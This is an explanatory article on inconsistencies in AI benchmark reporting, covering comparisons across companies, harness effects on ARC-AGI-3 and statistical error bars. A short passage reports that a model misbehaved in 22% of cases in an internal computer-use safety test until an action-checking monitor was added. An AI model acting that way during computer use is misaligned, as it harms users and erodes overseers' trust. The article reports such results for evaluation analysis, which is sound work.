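All four companies reported results for Claude Opus 5 that week, sometimes with very different scores on benchmarks with the same name. Two examples are OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test with 108 tasks, and AutomationBench, Zapier's test of business tasks.

| Who published the score for Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks only | AutomationBench |
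|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% | 26.9% |
| Google | 75.4% | – | – |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | – | 26.9% |
| Meta | 68.3% | 31.4% | 50.3% |

Most of the difference on OSWorld seems to come from the tasks. Anthropic used the authors' August 2026 version with their later corrections, and also applied fixes to the task setup and grading scripts that it had reported to them. It reran Opus 5 under these conditions and said that the new results replace those in its July system card and are not directly comparable with results on earlier versions. The fixes probably make the test more accurate, since a model cannot pass a broken task.

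In *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, Zeeb (2026) says Anthropic's launch table has no OSWorld scores for rival models because of this change. But Google then copied Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5 into its own table, where, according to the website Agentpedia, it appears beside 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unless Google ran Gemini with the same fixes, some of that 16-point gap comes from the difference in tasks. The choice didn't help Google, since a lower score for Opus 5 would have made Gemini look better.

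OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. The benchmark's developers had run Claude on this subset under the official settings, and OpenAI says in a footnote that it did not use Anthropic's modified tasks. The decision was sound, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, because Astra's 72.6% was ahead of the 70.2% for Opus 5 but behind Anthropic's own figure of 75.4%.

The row has no score for Fable 5.1, which beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points in Anthropic's test. If the same gap held on the offline tasks, Fable 5.1 would score about 72.7%, level with Astra. This estimate is rough, but it is a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's best computer use model.

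Meta's 68.3% is harder to explain. According to Marie, Meta took comparison scores from its own tests, official leaderboards or the rivals' announcements. The most likely cause is that the score comes from an earlier version of the tasks, but Meta's results table doesn't list the version. The source of a score affects the ranking. In Meta's table, Muse Spark 1.3 completes 32.0% of whole tasks and beats Opus 5 by 0.6 points, which is less than one task. If the table used Anthropic's figure of 39.6% for Opus 5, Muse Spark would trail by more than seven points, although that comparison would be unfair to Meta unless it also ran Muse Spark on the corrected tasks.

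On AutomationBench, the score Meta reports for Opus 5 is nearly twice the one Anthropic reports. For Sol, Meta reports 46.7%, while Anthropic reports 19.6% and OpenAI 18.1%. Differences this large surely can't be due to the models alone. Anthropic's figures come from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses tasks that developers can't see. Meta may have used different tasks or given credit for partly finished ones.

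A model that appears in both tables can serve as a reference point. Muse Spark 1.3 was 0.7 points behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra was 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's. Astra is therefore probably the stronger of the two on this kind of task, even though it scored 41.4% in OpenAI's table and Muse Spark scored 49.6% in Meta's. This comparison is reliable only if both versions of the test rank models in roughly the same order, and both do put Opus 5 ahead of Sol.

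Safety filters can also make a comparison uneven between one company's own models. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon with its filters on and the earlier Claude models with theirs off. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%. The filters ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, which Anthropic counted as failures. If all four had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%, still below Opus 5. In another 11 trials, a weaker model took over some or all of the work after a refusal. The filters may therefore account for part of the gap, though a customer would have the same kind of filters.

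### How the SWE-bench Verified setup changed

Companies also change how they run a benchmark from one release to the next. SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, was the usual coding test in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran it as follows.

| Model | Tasks | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
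| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the same as Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | Average of 4 trials |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and a tool for submitting the answer; average of 10 trials |

Google had given few details for Gemini 2.5, so its earlier setup is unclear.

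Going from 5 to 25 trials makes the average score steadier, cutting its random variation by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5), but doesn't change the expected score. Turning on reasoning or adding a tool can raise or lower it. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were run with different reasoning settings, so the published scores can't show how much of the difference between them comes from the model and how much from the setting.

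The effect of the missing tasks is easy to bound. Suppose a model scores *s* on *n* of the *N* tasks. If it would have failed all the missing tasks, its score on the full set would be *sn/N*. If it would have solved them all, its score would be (*sn* + *N* − *n*)/*N*.

OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, using the same 477 tasks as for o3-mini. GPT-5 therefore solved about 357.3 tasks on average. Its score on all 500 tasks would be between 71.5%, if it solved none of the 23 missing tasks, and 76.1%, if it solved all of them. Both extremes are unlikely. If the missing tasks were about as hard for GPT-5 as the rest, its score would stay near 74.9%, and if it solved half of them, its score would fall to 73.8%.

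This matters when models' scores are close. A rival with 74.5% on all 500 tasks would rank below GPT-5 in a table, but GPT-5 would stay ahead on the full set only if it solved at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks. Nobody can tell from the published score whether it would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is missing 11 tasks, so its possible scores on the full set span a narrower range of 2.2 points.

Much of this drift may have ordinary causes. Some tasks may not run on a company's servers, or a few trials may crash shortly before a launch that the company doesn't want to delay. The benchmark has since lost its importance. OpenAI stopped using it after finding faulty tasks, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports three other versions of SWE-bench instead.

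### Voting and tools

The way mathematics scores are measured has changed similarly. On AIME, OpenAI scored o1 on the most common of 64 answers to each question and o3 on the most common of 8. By GPT-5, it had apparently stopped doing this and was letting the model use tools.

The number of votes can change a score a lot. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority of 8 independent answers will be right about 71% of the time, and the majority of 64 about 95% of the time. More votes make the model do worse on a question where it usually picks the wrong answer.

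Voting led to a public dispute when xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's chart for AIME 2025 compared Grok 3's 93.3%, from 64 votes per question, with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left out their model's score with 64 votes. o3-mini-high scored higher than Grok 3 when each model had one attempt per question. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each other.

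xAI had disclosed the method, and "cons@64" is an accurate label. But few readers would have known what it meant, and the chart invited them to compare the heights of two bars that measured different things. A fair chart would have shown both models with one attempt, both with 64, or all four results.

Tools can make an even larger difference. On Chartography, which tests whether models can read specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the image. Surge AI, the company that made the benchmark, tested Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash without tools, so comparing their scores with Fable 5.1's 86.2% would mostly measure the effect of the tools. Anthropic labels the two conditions in its chart.

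The effect of tools on scores varies too much for readers to apply a standard correction. On GDP.pdf, a test about long professional documents, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse with tools (85.1%) than without (85.4%). When OpenAI reported GPT-5's AIME results, it rightly warned readers not to compare scores with tools directly to scores without them.

### When different setups are reasonable

Quoting a rival's published score has two advantages over testing the rival's model oneself. The rival's engineers know how to get the best out of their model, while a competitor might choose poor settings through ignorance or lack of interest. Readers can also check a published score at its source. Marie argues that quoting a score can be better than re-running the model, provided that the company names the source and the test conditions are the same.

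Cost is a weaker argument, at least for the largest companies. On the DeepSWE leaderboard in June, Fable 5 cost $21.63 per task at its highest effort setting, so five trials on all 113 tasks would cost about $12,000. Time is a better argument, since OpenAI released Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a single FrontierSWE v2 task.

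There is also a case for giving each model its own tools, because companies train their models to work with particular software and many customers use them that way. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its models in Claude Code, its coding product, and quoted a leaderboard score for Sol in OpenAI's Codex, so each model had tools that its maker had designed for it.

One SWE-bench leaderboard takes the opposite approach and gives every model the same system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a task). Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, considers this important for a fair comparison but points out that it leaves out the quality of each company's own harness and prompts. The Terminal-Bench scores would be more useful to someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex, while the leaderboard would better suit a developer who plans to build software that can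 switch between models.

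## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested both harnesses on the same set of games, so the results isolate the effect of the harness better than most comparisons do. The foundation published them on the day OpenAI released the model.

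### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and selecting a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

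Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests companies' models on another 55, the "semi-private" set. It doesn't publish these games, but it has to send them to the companies' servers during a test. It reserves the remaining 55 for a competition.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level a model finishes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical person needed by the number the model took, and squares the result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions. A model that also takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level counts as zero. A model that takes fewer actions than the human baseline can get up to 115% on a level, which helps make up for extra actions on another level in the same game.

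Each level in a game is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 counts three times as much. In a game with five levels, a model that fails only the last one can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all the games.

A model could score about 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline in most games and completing no levels in the rest. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the puzzles.

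The human baseline is also harder to match than its name suggests. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played games they had never seen. The baseline for each level is the median among the people who finished it, and many didn't. Only 2 of the 14 people who tried the public game bp35 completed it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set, so a model that scores 100% does much better than that tester.

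### What the two harnesses do

In the standard harness, every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. On each turn, the harness sends the model the history and the current grid as text. The model reasons privately, then replies with its next action and any notes. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the history.

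OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) identifies two things that this harness discards. One is the model's private reasoning, which the harness removes after every action. Suppose a model works out on its third move that clicking a blue tile rotates a door. If it doesn't write that down in its reply, it has to work it out again on the fourth move.

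The harness also deletes the earliest messages when the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history can hold only about 42 grids. Level 6 of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the beginning of that level before it reaches the end.

The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness, uses the features each company has built to manage its own models' memory. For OpenAI's models, these are retained reasoning, which keeps the private reasoning in the conversation from one turn to the next, and compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

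### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI looked into the harness because GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set. It ran Sol on the 25 public games with and without the two features. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With both features on, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

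A harness can also raise a score by letting the model do more work, but here the model used far fewer tokens and still scored nearly three times as high. OpenAI's explanation is that Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every action, which fits both results.

In this experiment, OpenAI tested its own model and published no margin of error. It also reported a score only for the two features together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra leave little doubt that it is positive.

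The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in ARC Prize's testing. But Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its technical report but harder in its current testing policy. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the comparison probably favored Sol.

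### ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (to the nearest $100) for the semi-private set:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
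| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter raised the score by at least 35 points at every level of reasoning effort. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Across effort levels, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but varied by about three points in the adapter harness. The standard results alone would therefore suggest that reasoning effort matters much more on these games than it does with the adapter.

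The adapter runs were also cheaper. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were 3.66 times as fast. In the standard harness, the lower-effort runs cost more than the maximum-effort run, probably because a model that plays badly takes more turns, and ARC Prize pays to resend the history each turn.

Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which is odd. Without private reasoning, the model may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that working in private, where it is lost. If so, most of the adapter's huge effect at the "none" setting would have to come from compaction, because there would be hardly any private reasoning to retain. This is a guess, and testing each feature separately would settle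 it.

ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each condition once. The differences among the adapter scores may therefore be due to chance, and the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised is the highest of six results that were all close to the maximum. But chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 36 to 80 points between the harnesses. Repeating the tests would have been expensive, since the 12 runs cost about $359,000 at list prices, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy.

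### The comparison in OpenAI's table

OpenAI's results table lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. Astra's score came from the adapter harness and Sol's from the standard one. In a footnote to the 99.9%, OpenAI says that it ran Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. It doesn't name the settings there, give the 62.7%, or mention that Sol's score came from a different harness. The 96% of levels in Greg Kamradt's quotation also came from the adapter harness.

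Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who co-wrote the July post about the two settings, called the criticism of the Sol comparison "a fair ding" on the forum Hacker News. He explained that OpenAI had no semi-private score for Sol with the new settings, and guessed that it would be about 30%. That guess makes it possible to fill in all four combinations:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
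| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (Sanders's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the measured like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage used the mismatched pair. Astra's score is eight times Sol's in the standard harness and would be a little over three times Sol's in the adapter harness. OpenAI's table makes it look nearly 13 times as high.

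Of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, the new model accounts for about 55 if it is introduced before the harness changes, and about 70 if it is introduced afterward. The harness accounts for the remaining 22 to 37. The adapter would probably have raised the older model's score only to about 30%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model, and TNW's headline goes too far. OpenAI could have made a strong case for Astra by comparing 62.7% with 7.8%, and it had an independent source for both numbers.

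### Turn limits and safety checks

Harness effects also appear in tests of coding and computer use, though the published comparisons are rarely as clean. On OpenAI's test of 20 recent software flaws, Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which is about one more successful attack per run through the test. According to TNW, the higher score also reflects a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol, so the limits may explain only part of the gain.

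Relaxing a limit doesn't always raise scores. OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company says this had little effect because both models are fast enough to finish within the limit.

Software can also make the difference between models look smaller. In OpenAI's internal test of safety during computer use, Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. When OpenAI added Auto-review, a system that checks a model's actions, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. The rates without Auto-review are better evidence about the models themselves, while the rates with it are closer to what a customer using Auto-review would experience.

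Sometimes a company changes the model and the harness together and reports only the combined effect. OpenAI says computer use in Codex is now 1.9 times as fast on the Mind2Web benchmark. That figure combines Astra's efficiency with an update to the Codex harness, so a customer who uses Astra in other software shouldn't expect the same speedup.

### Should every model get the same harness?

ARC Prize built its benchmark to measure progress towards general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It therefore wants to see how a model handles an unfamiliar task without special preparation. It is concerned that engineers can put their own understanding of the games into a harness. As an extreme demonstration, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves made by people.

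A less extreme harness can have a similar problem. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could read the grids well, and that the harness had supplied a strategy that worked for some games and not for others.

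Purpose-built harnesses have since improved. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% this way, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two features on the same 25 games. The 95.35% score is somewhat generous, because the researchers used a higher effort setting to rerun games that scored below 80% and kept the better result. ARC Prize hasn't verified the score.

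OpenAI's two features differ from a harness like this because OpenAI didn't design them for ARC-AGI-3, and any developer using its API can turn them on. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this distinction in July, ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepting general settings. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company uses different settings, but thought this was fine as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

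OpenAI defends its settings by saying that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that removes this reasoning after every action puts the model in a situation that it wasn't trained for and that most customers will never create. This argument is good for predicting how well Astra will work in OpenAI's products, but weaker for judging which company has the best model, because an adapter score also depends on how well each company's software manages memory.

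The standard harness isn't perfectly neutral either. It gives every model the same interface, but that interface puts a model that relies on its earlier reasoning at a greater disadvantage than one that writes good notes. ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense, in a shorthand it invented for each game. This may partly explain why Astra did so much better than Sol in the standard harness. Whether note-taking should count depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, but a customer whose software already preserves the reasoning has less need for a model that takes good notes.

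The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the standard scores of three newer models in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably its adapter score. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points in the adapter harness. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the three models, while the standard scores still span more than 30 points. This is a practical reason to keep the standard harness, even for people who find OpenAI's argument convincing.

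Techniques can also move from the harness into the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, asking a model to reason step by step began as a technique that outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model, and ARC Prize expects the best general ideas in today's harnesses to become part of models too. Harnesses themselves also change. When OpenAI released Astra, it was already testing, in Codex, a replacement for compaction that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier conversation. An adapter score therefore reflects a company's software at a particular date as well as its model.

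In its spring technical report, ARC Prize planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. Since September, its policy has been to report standard and adapter results separately and label each. The standard score suits a reader who wants to compare models under one set of rules, or a developer whose software sends every model the same kind of request. The adapter score suits a customer who will use the model with its maker's own memory features. Readers still have to check which score they are looking at, because ARC Prize's overall list of results has a single column for ARC-AGI-3. That column lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, and anyone who copies those two numbers will repeat the mismatch in OpenAI's table.

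## How uncertain is a benchmark score, and do companies say so?

Chance alone can move a score on a test of about a hundred tasks by up to eight points in either direction, and companies seldom mention this in their release posts. On the 113-task coding test DeepSWE, for example, OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Even if both companies had used the same harness, a 6.7-point lead would be fairly weak evidence that Astra is the better coder.

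### Where the error comes from

DeepSWE's 113 tasks are a small sample of the similar tasks its creators could have written. Astra might have scored higher or lower on another 113.

A model's score also varies from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three openly available models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It used 12 configurations and ran each one ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Although nothing changed between runs, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead to an entirely different solution.

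The grader adds its own error. In June 2026, Datacurve changed how it runs and grades DeepSWE but kept the tasks. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) lists ten configurations tested both ways, whose scores changed by an average of 3.3 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Some of the movement is ordinary run-to-run variation, but that probably doesn't explain all of a nine-point rise.

Finally, a benchmark may not measure the ability a reader cares about. OfficeQA Pro is a set of questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the text extracted from the documents and measured 67.1%. Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave Claude Fable 5 (the same model with stricter safeguards) the pages as images and measured 57.9%. An office that works from scans should expect results closer to the lower score.

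The usual error bar covers variation from the choice of questions, from run to run, and from a grader's random errors. It doesn't cover a grader that is consistently too strict or too generous, or any gap between what the benchmark measures and the ability it is meant to test.

### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply long-established statistical methods to language model evaluations. AI companies had mostly ignored these methods when Miller, who works at Anthropic, published the paper. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The aim is to learn the model's average score across that population, and the published score is an estimate of it.

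Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task drawn from this population. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average result is *p*. The variance is the average squared distance from *p*:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Adding up the results of *n* independent tasks multiplies the variance by *n*. Dividing that total by *n*, to turn it into a score, divides the variance by *n*². The variance of the score is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error is its square root:

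SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Nobody knows the true *p*, so evaluators use the measured score in its place. For Astra on DeepSWE, this gives a standard error of √(0.741 × 0.259/113), or about 4.1 percentage points.

The average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. A 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Astra's interval is 74.1% ± 8.1 points, or 66% to 82%. Fable 5.1 has a standard error of 4.4 points and an interval of 59% to 76%.

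Because *n* is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. DeepSWE would need about 1,840 tasks to measure Astra's score to within two points.

The formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 100%. Grok 3's 93.3% on the 2025 AIME competition means 28 right answers out of 30, and the formula puts the upper end of the interval at 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays within the possible range, runs from 79% to 98%. For a perfect score, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from an independent evaluator, shows "±0.00" beside a score of 100% and also beside a score of 63.33%. The formula can't give a margin of zero for 63.33%, so that margin must measure something else.

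### This test, or all tests like it?

An error bar should account for the choice of questions only when the claim extends beyond the questions in the test. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on similar questions in general. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the simple formula gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

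In June, DeepSWE's public leaderboard gave Kimi K2.7 Code a score of 31% ± 1. The leaderboard's margins reflect only run-to-run variation, as Epoch AI notes, so they describe accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks. If the margin also accounted for the choice of tasks, a 95% interval for a single run would be about ±8.5 percentage points. A reader who wants to know how Kimi will do on other programming tasks needs this wider interval.

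The leaderboard's error margins ranged from 1 to 6 points across eight models. Datacurve runs each configuration only four times, which is too few to measure the spread of scores reliably. Even if all eight models were equally variable, the estimates would typically range from a quarter of the true spread to 1.8 times it. Kimi's ±1 may therefore be partly luck.

NIST's researchers also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which relates the odds of a correct answer to the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from the data. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its scores were similar to the simple averages and its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower, but it relies on more assumptions.

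The method can also separate inconsistency from uneven ability. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on a test of logical fallacies. They tended to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to change their answer to a fallacy question when asked again. A customer could perhaps avoid the kinds of table problem that a model fails, but would find it harder to predict its errors on fallacies.

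### What repeated trials can and can't fix

Running a test several times reduces run-to-run variation but leaves the choice of questions untouched. For a single run, the variance of the score splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = (variance between questions + variance within questions)/*n*

With *K* trials per question, the variance within questions shrinks to 1/*K* of its size, and the variance between questions stays the same.

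Devstral 2, the strongest model Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.15 points for a single run on 500 tasks, so run-to-run variation accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. Unlimited trials would lower the standard error to about 1.85 points. Repetition helps more when many questions are neither easy nor impossible for the model. In an example where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Miller calculates that four trials per question halve the variance, and that no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

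Treating repeated attempts at a task as if they were independent tasks can make a score look far too precise. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 five times on each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, for a total of 565 attempts. Putting *n* = 565 into the formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points, but Miller warns against pooling attempts like this. The correct method is to average the five results for each task first, then calculate the standard error across the 113 averages. If the variance in Fable 5.1's results split between tasks and runs in the same proportion as Devstral's, the standard error would be about 3.9 points.

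Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, doesn't remove all the randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still differ because the software that serves a model introduces small numerical differences. For one model, the setting also cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

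Related questions cause a similar problem to repeated trials. The benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will often misunderstand it in Thai. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

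Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two questions from the same group, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In results from Anthropic's models, this correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and tripled it on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. DeepSWE's tasks come from 91 code repositories, so the correction there would probably be small.

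### Is 74.1% really better than 67.4%?

If the results for Astra and Fable 5.1 are independent, the variances add:

SE(difference) = √(4.12² + 4.41²) ≈ 6.0 points

Dividing the 6.7-point lead by 6.0 gives *z* ≈ 1.1, below the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require to call a difference statistically significant. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 27% of the time.

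However, both models took the same 113 tasks, and some tasks are harder for every model. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each task, which removes the part of the luck that they share. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' task scores, then:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, gives typical correlations between frontier models of 0.3 to 0.7. For a single run of each model on DeepSWE, these would have the following effect:

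| Correlation | Tasks that only one model solves | Standard error of the lead | *z* | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 6.0 | 1.1 | −5.1 to +18.5 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 5.1 | 1.3 | −3.2 to +16.6 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 4.3 | 1.6 | −1.7 to +15.1 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 3.3 | 2.0 | +0.2 to +13.2 |

A net lead of about eight tasks is more convincing if the models disagree on 15 tasks than if they disagree on 47. At a correlation of 0.7, the lead just reaches significance. Both companies appear to have averaged several trials, which would raise *z* a little in every row. Astra may well be ahead, but settling the question requires the results for each task, which neither company included with its published score.

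Anthropic could compare its own models more cleanly. In November, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.3% on DeepSWE, again averaged over five trials, according to LLM Reference. That is 6.9 points more than Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran both tests, so it should be able to calculate the paired interval for that difference with little extra work.

The same mathematics can show in advance what a benchmark is able to detect. For a test with an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual significance level, the smallest detectable gap is:

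δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*)/*n*)

Here ω² is the variance of the true gap between the models from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's variance within questions. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes about 969 questions, even with no run-to-run variation. His example assumes a correlation of 0.5 but mistakenly uses ω² = 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third. With a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12 and the test needs about 730 questions. By either figure, most of the coding benchmarks in current release posts are far too small to detect a three-point gap.

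Under the same assumptions and with five trials per model, DeepSWE could reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. Unlimited trials would lower this only to 7.6 points. The test can therefore distinguish a strong coding model from a mediocre one, but it can't rank strong models whose scores are within two points of each other.

### The best of several runs

OpenAI published Astra's highest score at any effort level, which biases the reported score upward because the highest of several measurements is more likely to be lucky than unlucky.

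Suppose a model is equally good at six settings and the company runs each setting once. The errors are then six independent draws from a normal distribution. If φ is that distribution's density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw falls below *x*, the average of the largest draw is:

∫ 6*x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁵ d*x* ≈ 1.27

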